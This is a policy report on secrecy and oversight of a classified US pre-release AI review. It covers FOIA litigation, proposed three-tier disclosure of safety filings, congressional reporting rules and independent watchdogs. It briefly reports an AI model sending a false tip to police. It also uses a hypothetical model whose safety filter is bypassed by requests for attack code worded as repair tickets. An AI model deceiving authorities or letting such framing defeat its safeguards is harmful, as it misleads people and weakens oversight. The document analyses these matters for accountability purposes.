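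On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved, along with the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. It also asked for any separable parts of withheld records and a Vaughn index of whatever the agencies withheld.

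FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to answer, and Protect Democracy asked for faster treatment. According to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), the National Cyber Director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Three weeks after receiving the request, none of the other three agencies had addressed its substance.

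The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) did have a backlog. It reported 144 overdue requests for April to June, although it had received only 13 new ones and processed 110. Delay is common across the government. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request.

Protect Democracy sued in Washington on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) relied on the official's remark and on the text of the June order, which classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The group said it was not seeking classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its lawyers had reason to hurry because the legal protections on which GOLD EAGLE depended were due to lapse on 30 September, and Congress was deciding whether to renew them. They added that new models were going through the review every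 few weeks under rules that outsiders could not read.

The group asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a final ruling. In *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and release the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. They also cited the 2019 EPIC ruling. An injunction can speed up a request without settling which exemptions apply. In *Center for Public Integrity v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), an injunction led to the release of about 292 pages on military aid to Ukraine, but the two sides kept disputing the redactions.

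Pressure for release also came from outside the court. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Two Democratic senators followed with a letter about the AI industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 6 October).

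On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms for AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information described an agreement between the two sides that month. Such agreements usually settle what an agency will search for and when it will reply, but leave it free to claim exemptions.

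On 30 October, 12 weeks after the request, the National Cyber Director's office replied for all four agencies and withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. It said that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the office's letter and its index of the records, which Protect Democracy posted on its website.

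| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November. The letter gives only the government's position, and a judge could still reject all or part of it.

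### How strong are the government's reasons?

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, and courts do not usually treat an anonymous remark to a reporter as an official disclosure. Or someone may have classified the framework later. The 2009 secrecy order allows officials to classify a record after a FOIA request arrives, but they must do so document by document, under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official. A judge could ask who classified the framework and when.

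If the framework was already classified when officials went over it with AI companies on 4 August, everyone in the meeting had to have a clearance and a need to know. The messages about trusted partners raise the same problem, because most of them were emails and officials may send classified information only to cleared people over approved secure systems.

The letter also describes the harm oddly, saying that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase matches none of the three levels in the 2009 order and seems to fall between Secret and Top Secret. This may be careless drafting, but it gives Protect Democracy a reason to ask which level the official chose.

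For exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects technical details of threats, and of defences against them, that companies and others share with the government. The government wrote the framework itself, so the law looks like a poor fit unless the framework quotes such details. If it does, officials could remove the quotations and release the rest.

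Exemption 5 suits the draft order much better than the framework. The draft dates from nine days before the President signed the final version, and it includes discussion involving the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Officials need to be able to argue about a draft in private. The framework was finished, and officials had shown it to people outside the government. The privilege for presidential communications can sometimes cover finished documents, so it may be the government's best argument for withholding the framework under this exemption.

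The government's case for withholding the partners' names is more plausible. According to the index, officials compiled the list of partners from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. A developer might well lose business if competitors saw its customer list, and exemption 4 is meant to prevent that kind of harm. But 46 pages of messages presumably contain more than names. A sentence explaining the conditions of early access, for example, would not reveal a customer.

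Although officials refused to release any of the records, the public learned from the index that the framework was only seven pages long. The dates show that officials were clearing partners for early access five weeks before they finished the framework. The reference to customer lists suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials then approve or reject them, which would favour companies that already buy from the largest AI developers.

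The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, and the only record it lists on the legal authority behind both programmes is the draft executive order. There may be no separate legal memorandum, or the search may have missed one. Protect Democracy could ask the court to make the agencies explain how they searched.

A judge could read all 60 pages in an afternoon. By inspecting them in private, the judge could probably settle whether officials could release some of the framework, since its headings and any passages that repeat the published order can hardly be secret. The judge is much less likely to order complete disclosure, because judges are reluctant to overrule officials on exemption 1.

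The case could easily have been impossible to bring, because courts have held that FOIA does not apply to the President's immediate staff or the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy in the White House. The Office of the National Cyber Director accepts that FOIA applies to it. In March it proposed its own rules for handling requests, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). Anyone designing a classified track should therefore give its records to an office that must answer FOIA requests.

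### Publishing first, with gaps

Under FOIA, a member of the public has to know that a record exists, ask for it and often pay lawyers to pursue it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that has not become law, would instead require developers to publish documents, but would let them black out certain passages.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes duties that grow with the size of the company. Every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, covering its abilities, intended uses and risks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in recent AI spending would also have to pay for an independent audit each year and publish a redacted version. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, who could read the unredacted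 material at any time.

Developers could redact passages in their transparency reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summary does not list the grounds for redacting an audit. A company that broke its transparency duties could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

A published audit with redactions would be much more useful than an index of 60 withheld pages. Readers could see, for instance, that an auditor had checked a developer's safeguards, even if the description of one safeguard was blacked out. The reports would also appear on a schedule, so the public would not have to guess what to request.

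The ground for withholding "risk-prevention mechanisms" is too broad, though. Readers most need to know whether a model's safeguards work, and a developer could use this ground to hide a safeguard's failure. A better rule would let developers withhold details that would help someone defeat a safeguard but require them to publish how often it failed.

The summary also mentions no duty to explain each redaction. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires developers to describe the character of what they redact and justify it, as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, and the summary names SB 53 as a closely related law. Unless Congress copied California's rule, Americans could end up with more published reports but weaker explanations of the redactions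 in them.

### Splitting a filing into three versions

A regulator that receives safety reports from developers can avoid many of these disputes by sorting the material when it arrives. The procedure below produces a short public version with no redactions, a redacted version of the full report, and a classified supplement. It would work under the FRONTIER Act or in a voluntary scheme. The time limits are suggestions.

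1. The developer writes the unclassified report in numbered paragraphs. If its cleared staff need to use classified information, they write a separate supplement on an approved government system and copy the original classification markings.
2. The developer marks the exact words it wants to withhold. For each deletion it gives the ground, the harm it expects from disclosure, and a date or event after which the words can come out. "Proprietary" is not a sufficient explanation.
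3. A disclosure officer at the regulator, who took no part in testing the model, accepts or rejects each deletion within ten working days. The developer then has five working days to object before the regulator publishes anything.
4. An official with authority to classify checks whether the remaining facts would reveal a secret when read together. If they would, the official classifies the smallest possible passage and records a name, a reason and an end date.
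5. The developer writes the public version from the text that remains. Someone cleared to read the supplement compares the two and rejects any statement that would mislead the public. A developer could not write "testers found no serious weakness" if the supplement described one.
6. The regulator publishes the public version, the redacted version and a log of the deletions on the same day. The log also gives the supplement's length and classification level.
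7. When an end date or event arrives, the regulator publishes the withheld words or adds a new reason to the log.

Three facts about Heron, the invented model, would appear as follows. Its safety filter is supposed to refuse requests for code that attacks computers.

| Fact | Public version | Redacted version | Classified supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter missed 12 of 200 such requests, all worded as repair tickets | "The filter missed 6% of requests for attack code." | "The filter missed 12 of 200 requests for attack code, all (withheld: security, until the filter is repaired)." | Not needed |
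| The developer licensed training code from a named supplier | "Training data included licensed code." | "The developer licensed code from (withheld: trade secret, until the contract ends)." | Not needed |
| The NSA has seen a foreign group use the same wording against another model | "A classified supplement describes a further concern about the filter." | The same sentence, with the supplement's entry number | The group, the evidence and the NSA's advice |

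The regulator would also keep the complete unclassified report, so its staff could read the trade secrets without opening the supplement. If someone later filed a FOIA request, the log would already contain most of a Vaughn index, written while people still remembered why they made each deletion.

The two time limits total three weeks, which would fit within the 30 days of early access in the June order if the developer filed at the start. A developer that filed late could still release its model but would have to publish the redacted version afterwards. In rare cases, even an entry in the log could expose an intelligence source. The regulator's head should then have to approve the omission in writing and set a date to reconsider it.

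## Reporting classified findings to Congress

FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress. A committee could demand the 60 pages that officials withheld from Protect Democracy, and issue a subpoena if the officials refused. But legislators can only ask for secrets they have reason to suspect exist, and Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to report to Congress. What legislators learn about the secret tests depends on older intelligence laws and on officials' willingness to brief them. Several bills would add new reporting duties, but Congress has not passed them.

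### Who in Congress can read secrets

Members of Congress can receive classified information by virtue of their office, without a background investigation. House members must first sign an oath not to disclose it except as the House or its rules allow. The Senate does not require such an oath of all its members. Officials still require members to have a need to know, so they may refuse a member of the agriculture committee who asks for the NSA's test results on an AI model.

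Congressional staff need clearances to read classified reports. Since 2021, each senator has been allowed one personal aide with SCI access, while House members' personal aides have generally been limited to Top Secret. A representative on the science committee might therefore read an SCI report on a model's hacking ability but have no aide in her office who is cleared to read it. The intelligence and armed services committees have more cleared staff of their own.

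Agencies usually keep control of the documents. Officials bring them to a secure room in the Capitol complex, where a member reads them and leaves any notes behind. To compare the results for two models tested six months apart, the member would have to go back and rely on officials to bring both files.

### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

The National Security Act of 1947, as later amended, requires intelligence agencies to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures and significant planned activities. Congress had used the same phrase in 1946 to describe the Atomic Energy Commission's duty to a joint committee. The intelligence agencies' duty has no general deadline, and they must carry it out with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. They have sometimes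 treated those words as permission to delay reports or leave things out.

It is unclear whether the reporting duty covers a test of an American company's AI model. Officials could call the test part of the NSA's defensive work. The case for reporting would be stronger if the testers copied their tasks from foreign operations the NSA had intercepted. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so the duty does not cover tests it runs alone. Congress could settle the matter by stating in law that the duty includes classified tests of commercial models.

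The President can limit notice of a covert action, a secret operation to influence events abroad, to eight members of Congress: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. To do so, the President must decide that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests make the limit essential, and give the reasons in writing.

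Testing a model is not covert action, so this provision gives officials no basis for telling only eight people about a test. But administrations have extended the practice beyond covert action before. After 2001, George W. Bush's administration told only a few congressional leaders about the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans' international communications.

### How the Senate can publish a secret

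Senate Resolution 400, which created the Intelligence Committee in 1976, sets out how the Senate can release classified information without the President's consent.

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the executive branch wants to keep the information secret, the committee informs the Senate's leaders and then the President.
3. The President has five days to object personally in writing, and must certify that the danger outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
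4. After an objection, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session.
5. Senators vote in open session, without revealing the information. They can release all or part of it, keep it secret, or send it back to the committee for a final decision.

As far as the public record shows, the Senate has never used this procedure to overrule a President. In April 2014 the committee voted to publish the summary of its report on CIA interrogations, but sent it to the executive branch for declassification. The two sides argued over redactions until December. A delay that long would make many AI findings obsolete, though the committee could still threaten a vote to bargain for a quicker release.

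Only the Intelligence Committee can start the process under the resolution. If the Commerce Committee thought the NSA should publish its threshold for covered models, it would have to persuade the Intelligence Committee to act. The House has a similar procedure for its own intelligence committee.

### Separate committees for AI law and secret findings

Most AI bills go to committees that seldom receive intelligence. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, the House sent the AI Incident Reporting Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October 2026. Senator Warner's bill also went to the Commerce Committee, although he is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee.

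The U.S. Senate sent an earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), to its Commerce Committee even though the bill dealt with biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking threats. The bill's sponsors included Jack Reed, who then chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Angus King, who sat on both Armed Services and Intelligence. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to coordinate with the NSA and report to Congress on unforeseen risks. The bill lapsed two weeks after the referral, when that Congress ended.

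Classified findings usually go to the intelligence and armed services committees, which oversee the NSA. Each intelligence committee must include members of its chamber's appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs and judiciary committees. The rules reserve no seats for members of the commerce or science committees, though some may happen to sit on an intelligence committee as well.

The Commerce Committee could write a testing threshold into law without knowing that secret tests had shown it to be too high. Members of the Intelligence Committee might know this but have no chance to amend the bill until it reached the Senate floor.

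Under Senate Resolution 400, the Intelligence Committee can share classified information with another committee or senator, but must keep a written record of who received it. The National Security Act also requires both intelligence committees to alert other committees to intelligence matters that need their attention. Regular joint briefings on AI would be more reliable, because the Commerce Committee cannot request a finding if it does not know the finding exists.

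### Choosing a form of report

A public report with a classified annex is usually the best form for regular reporting. Anyone can read the main conclusions, and the public knows that an annex exists. But officials can move everything important into the annex. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) discourages this for reports on emergency orders by requiring them to be unclassified "to the maximum extent practicable". Congress could go further and require the public part to give the overall result of each review.

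Sometimes even the subject of a report is secret, for example when testers rely on a spy's account of a foreign hacking tool. Officials then need to send Congress a separate classified report. It can include details that could not be published, but fewer people will read it, and nobody without access to classified reports can tell whether Congress received it on time.

Briefings are faster than written reports and let members ask questions, but officials control what to show. A member who does not know that testers also ran a model without its safeguards may never ask for those results. Committees can reduce this problem by requiring a written summary before the briefing and keeping a transcript.

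When a danger is urgent, Congress needs a short notice by a set deadline, but it is hard to decide when the deadline should start. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring notice within a week of discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and notice.

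Federal agencies have begun to build their own channels for reporting AI incidents. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for AI companies to report incidents. Hoefer reported that NIST, the NSA and CISA also published voluntary practices, with channels for companies to report incidents and near-misses to the three agencies. These reports go to the executive branch, so Congress would need to be notified separately.

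### What Congress would receive

The table compares what agencies must report to Congress about AI under the June order, the latest defence authorisation act in force and four proposals. The FRONTIER Act turned one part of an earlier discussion draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The draft is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June.

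| Law or proposal | What Congress receives | Who receives it | When | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | No report | Nobody | No date | None |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 (in force) | A Pentagon steering committee's findings on advanced AI | Defence committees | By 31 January 2027 | Written report |
| Warner's bill | A plan from NIST and CISA for security risks from AI | Congress | After they review their programmes on software flaws | Not specified |
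| Warner's bill | A report on standards for reporting software flaws | Commerce, intelligence and judiciary committees, Senate Homeland Security and House Oversight | 180 days after an evaluation | Not specified |
| Warner's bill | A report on flaws in AI models and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Intelligence, armed services, homeland security and judiciary committees | 90 days after enactment | Not specified |
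| Warner's bill | The Director of National Intelligence's report on flaws that AI finds | Intelligence committees | 90 days after enactment | Not specified |
| Warner's bill | An assessment of the intelligence-sharing pilot | Intelligence committees | 90 days before the pilot ends | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex |
| FRONTIER Act | Each emergency order restricting a model, and the reasons | Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, both judiciary committees | Within 3 days | Unclassified where practicable, with an optional classified annex |
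| FRONTIER Act | A report on the use of emergency orders | The same four committees | Every six months | The same |
| FRONTIER Act | A summary of safety incidents | Congress | Yearly, from January 2028 | Anonymised, without damaging national security information |
| Great American AI Act draft | A CAISI report that covers new capabilities relevant to national security | House Science, Senate Commerce | Yearly, within 90 days of the President's budget | Not specified |
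| Great American AI Act draft | A summary of safety incidents | Congress | Yearly, from January 2028 | Anonymised, without damaging national security information |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Notice of developers' reports on dangerous incidents and capabilities | Both parties' leaders in each chamber, and six committee chairs | 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or ongoing; 30 days for supplemental reports | Not specified |

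Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate would require the most reports, but it would not require the NSA to give Congress its test results, either in the five reports or separately. The bill would still expand the work of the NSA's AI Security Center, which the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 gave a basis in law. The bill's AI Risk Board would not have to report to Congress. The report on the pilot would be due nearly three years after the pilot began.

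The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act draft both keep information that could damage national security out of their yearly incident summaries to Congress. A classified annex would let Congress see that information. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to justify their redactions and send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department, but it would not send those copies to Congress. The bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office omits both requirements.

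The AI Incident Reporting Act is the fastest of the proposals, but its list of recipients favors the majority party. It includes six of the eight people who receive limited notice of covert action and omits the senior minority members of the intelligence committees, including Warner. With Republicans in control of both chambers, eight of the ten recipients would be Republicans. Adding the senior minority member of each committee would bring the total to 16, still a small group.

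That bill also does not guarantee that Congress will learn of less urgent dangers. According to a press release posted by Capitol Releases, Congress would hear within 48 hours about findings such as evidence that a model can improve itself. But the bill sets that deadline only for reports that present an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. If a developer reports a less urgent danger and never files a supplemental report, the Commerce Secretary does not have to tell Congress.

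### How foreign-investment reviews reach Congress

Congress already has a working model for reviews that involve both company secrets and intelligence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, examines whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act requires CFIUS to report to Congress in three ways.

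When CFIUS closes a case without referring it to the President, it sends a certified notice to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. The notice also goes to the chairs and senior minority members of the banking and financial services committees, and of the committees overseeing the agency that led the case. If the purchase involves critical infrastructure, the senators and representative from the place where the business is based also receive it. CFIUS can combine its notices into a monthly document.

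Any of these members can then ask for a briefing, which CFIUS must give promptly. CFIUS can classify the briefing if necessary, and the members' cleared staff can attend.

CFIUS also sends Congress a yearly report. It can classify parts of it but must make an unclassified version public. In the public version for 2023, CFIUS reported that companies had filed 233 full notices and that 128 of them had led to an investigation, but it did not disclose what intelligence agencies thought of any buyer.

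The rule about the lead agency is the most useful feature for AI, because Congress would not have to guess which agency will test models in five years. If the NSA led a test, the notice would go to the intelligence and armed services committees as well as the commerce committees. If the Energy Department led one, its oversight committees would receive the notice instead of the NSA's.

Copying the whole CFIUS system would not be enough, because CFIUS reports only after it finishes a case, and the June order does not require the AI review to end in a formal decision that officials could report. De Mooy suggests limiting the possible outcomes to release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named legal power. Officials would explain each outcome in writing. A notice to Congress could then give the outcome and the reason, even if the test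 results stayed secret.

### Tracing a power-grid finding

Suppose the NSA tests Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, and finds on 15 February that the model can disable a controller that opens and closes circuit breakers on the power grid. The NSA tells Heron's developer the same day. The developer plans to release the model to trusted partners on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April. To compare the proposals, assume that each has become law, its rules are in force, and the developer is large enough to be covered.

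| Scheme | Who in Congress must learn of the finding | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | No date |
| National Security Act | Both intelligence committees, if the test counts as an intelligence activity | No fixed date |
| Warner's bill | Nobody | No date |
| FRONTIER Act | Four committees, if the Commerce Secretary restricts Heron | Three days after the order |
| Great American AI Act draft | House Science and Senate Commerce, if CAISI puts it in the yearly report | About early May |
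| AI Incident Reporting Act | Ten leaders and chairs, if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 24 February |
| A system like CFIUS | Leaders, commerce committees and the committees that oversee the NSA | After the review ends, possibly in a monthly notice |

Under the June order, the NSA's director could brief the intelligence committees on 16 February or leave them to find out after the release. The latest authorisation acts would not help much, because Congress would be unlikely to learn about a dangerous controller from a steering committee's report on advanced AI in time to act.

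Under the FRONTIER Act, the finding would not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has lost control of Heron and no harm has occurred. Congress would learn of it within days only if the Secretary decided that Heron posed an imminent catastrophic risk and issued an emergency order. If the Secretary signed a provisional order on 20 February, the four committees would have a copy by 23 February. The public might not see it, since the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. If the Secretary decided not to act, the committees would not learn of that decision.

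The Great American AI Act draft defines incidents more broadly, to include a failure of a model's safeguards. If Heron's safeguards should have blocked the attack, the developer would have to tell CAISI by 2 March. Congress might later see the case counted anonymously in a yearly total. CAISI's separate report on new capabilities could describe it in more detail, but by May the public would have been using Heron for a month.

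Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the ability to attack critical infrastructure is reportable even when it appears only in a test. The developer would have to report it by 22 February, or sooner if the danger was imminent, and the Commerce Secretary would have 48 hours to tell Congress. But the developer could argue that the danger was not imminent while Heron stayed in the laboratory. If the Secretary agreed and the developer filed a supplemental report on 1 March, Congress might not hear until 31 March, the day before the public release.

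Relying on the developer has a further weakness, because the June order gives the developer no right to see the test results. If the NSA told it nothing and it had not found the problem itself, the developer would have nothing to report.

A better rule would require the agency that confirms such a finding to notify Congress directly within 72 hours. The notice should reach its leaders and the intelligence, armed services, commerce and energy committees before the model leaves the laboratory. The AI Incident Reporting Act is the only proposal that would notify anyone on the Senate energy committee, which deals with much of federal electricity policy, and it would notify only the chair.

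### Members who know but cannot speak

Briefing more members may achieve little if they cannot discuss what they learn. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the programme without consulting staff or counsel. The letter did not become public until December 2005, after the press had exposed the surveillance.

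A member briefed on Heron would have a similar problem. To judge the finding, she would need to know whether the controller was a realistic copy, how many attempts Heron needed and whether a skilled hacker could have done the same without it. A university engineer could help her but probably has no clearance. The briefing may also make her more cautious about repeating facts she had already read in a newspaper.

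As a last resort, members can reveal classified findings in Congress, where the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But few members would do this over one AI test, because either chamber can punish its own members for revealing secrets, even by expelling them, and an agency might tell the whole committee less afterwards.

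Cleared technical staff would help most before a decision. Each committee that handles AI law could employ two or three engineers with SCI access who do not work for the agencies or the developers. They could read the full test results and tell members which questions to ask. New staff may wait months for clearances, so committees would have to hire them before the next urgent finding. If Congress created Warner's Board, it could also let committees consult the Board's cleared outside experts.

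Even with good advice, members need something they can say in public. Officials could agree on an unclassified summary when they send the secret report. For Heron, it might say that an unreleased model had disabled power equipment in a test and that agencies would test it again before release. Members could quote that in a hearing without naming the controller. Their cleared staff could check that the summary did not understate the finding. De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and to tell the public promptly when a review leads to a restriction.

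A fixed declassification date would help members judge officials' decisions later, though the release would come too late for an urgent vote. Officials could release the Heron report once utilities had repaired the controller, or after a year if that came first. To keep it secret for longer, they would have to give the committees a written reason and a new date. They might renew the secrecy repeatedly, but members would know each time.

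Deadlines also need consequences, since an agency can miss them. De Mooy proposes that a missed report trigger a notice to Congress or an inspector general, and that repeated failures force Congress to decide whether the programme continues. That would be hard to apply to the June order, because Congress did not create the scheme. Congress could still use its control of agencies' budgets, for example by withholding some testing funds until the reports arrive.

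## Independent checks on a classified track

A committee that reads the NSA's report on Heron still has to trust that the testers were competent and reported everything they found. Checking this takes someone with a clearance, a right to see the raw results, and a job that the agency under review can't end. Several watchdogs meet some of these requirements, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't direct any of them to examine the AI tests.

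### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from inside and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The NSA has its own. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, an office created in 2010, can look across all 18 intelligence agencies and offices. By law, this office has "direct access" to the information it needs, whatever its classification, and can question any intelligence employee or contractor and issue subpoenas. The Director of National Intelligence can stop one of its investigations to protect vital national security interests, but must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days.

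The office's access is weaker in practice. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community describes "substantive delays" in getting information between October 2025 and March 2026. The office has no direct computer access to most records outside the Director's headquarters, so it often has to request them from staff who work closely with, or even for, the people under investigation. If an investigator suspected that NSA testers had omitted a bad result on Heron, the testers' own manager might retrieve the files.

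Responsibility for the AI tests is also split among several agencies and White House offices. The inspectors general of the NSA, the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce could each examine one agency's part, and the White House offices have no inspector general. Congress solved a similar problem by requiring seven inspectors general, including those for Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies, to report jointly every two years on how the government shares information about cyber threats. Congress could ask the same seven for a joint report on the AI tests.

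Inspectors general depend on job security for their independence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

The public may learn little even from a thorough investigation. The DoD Office of Inspector General released only a notice of its *Management Advisory* (2025), disclosing that the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the work in a classified annex and that no redacted version is available. The intelligence inspector general has a better practice. Since late 2025, the office has written separate classified and public versions of its half-yearly report, each of which makes sense on its own.

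### The Government Accountability Office

The GAO works for Congress, so no agency head can dismiss its auditors. It can examine most federal programmes when a committee asks, demand the records, and sue an agency that refuses. It doesn't need a role in the June order to do this, though Hickok (2026) objects that the order gives it none, in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

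Intelligence is the main exception. The President can prevent the GAO from suing for records of foreign intelligence activities. Under a 2011 intelligence directive, agencies are to cooperate with the GAO in general but withhold information about core activities, such as collection operations and analysis. The GAO could therefore probably check how CAISI chooses its tests, how long reviews take and whether agencies protect the models that companies lend them. But the NSA could refuse to show the GAO hacking tasks based on foreign operations.

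The GAO's record suggests that its review would still be worth having. It found that most of the government's data on clearance times was inaccurate, which nobody could have spotted from the published averages. Agencies don't have to follow the GAO's recommendations, but it keeps a public list of the ones they have ignored.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes, can read classified records in any executive agency but can only give advice. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis, and Congress ended the programme the next year.

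The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. On 27 January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025). One Republican seat was already empty, which left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered the Board to treat two of the three Democrats as still in office, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

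Williams was still a member on 21 April 2026, when she spoke at a conference in Venice, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. Unless the Senate has filled at least two seats since then, the Board has no quorum. The Board did publish a report on foreign surveillance in 2026, but a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* said that without a quorum it could not publish, for example, a study of facial recognition at airports that had taken several years.

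Even a full Board might have no authority over the AI tests, because a test of how well a model attacks power stations isn't obviously a counter-terrorism programme. The Board's recent history is more useful as a warning to anyone designing a new one. A President can stop a small board from working without abolishing it, by removing enough members to break the quorum.

### Cleared advocates in the surveillance court

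The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance, usually after hearing only the government's side. Since 2015 the law has required the court to keep a list of at least five outside advocates eligible for access to classified information. When a case raises a new or significant question of law, the judge must appoint an advocate or issue a finding that an appointment would not be appropriate. The advocate sees the government's application and whatever else the court considers relevant, then argues the other side. Advocates cannot choose their cases or appeal when they lose.

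Advocates have won some important arguments before the court. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information on Americans broke the law. The judge agreed in part, the government lost an appeal, and the FBI had to change its rules and record such searches.

Nobody has this job in the AI tests, and no judge hears the argument, but the idea could work without a court. When the NSA's director proposes a threshold for covered models, a cleared outsider could write the best case that it is too high or too low, and the director would have to answer in writing. An inspector general or a committee could later read both papers. This would cost very little and would record the disagreement at the time of the decision.

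### Appeals against classification

Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. If the agency refuses, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence's office and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can also vote when its own information is involved. The panel can overrule an agency, but the President can reverse its decision.

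The panel often sides with requesters but is very slow. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) says the panel decided 14 appeals that year, covering 33 documents. It released 20 documents in full and six in part, and kept seven secret. It closed another 44 appeals on procedural grounds or because the requester withdrew, received 34 new ones, and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, the backlog would shrink by 24 appeals a year and take about 50 years to clear.

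According to notices from the Information Security Oversight Office, the panel's releases in 2026 included documents from appeals numbered 2008 to 2019. At that pace, an appeal over Heron's test results might succeed in the late 2030s, when the results would be of only historical interest.

People who already have access to a secret can instead challenge its classification inside the agency and then take the challenge to the panel. Cleared company engineers can do this too, so a developer's staff could formally dispute the NSA's decision to classify a finding about their own model. The panel heard only one such challenge in the 2024 fiscal year, from someone at the NSA. The challenger lost, but the panel told the NSA to mark more precisely which parts of the information were secret.

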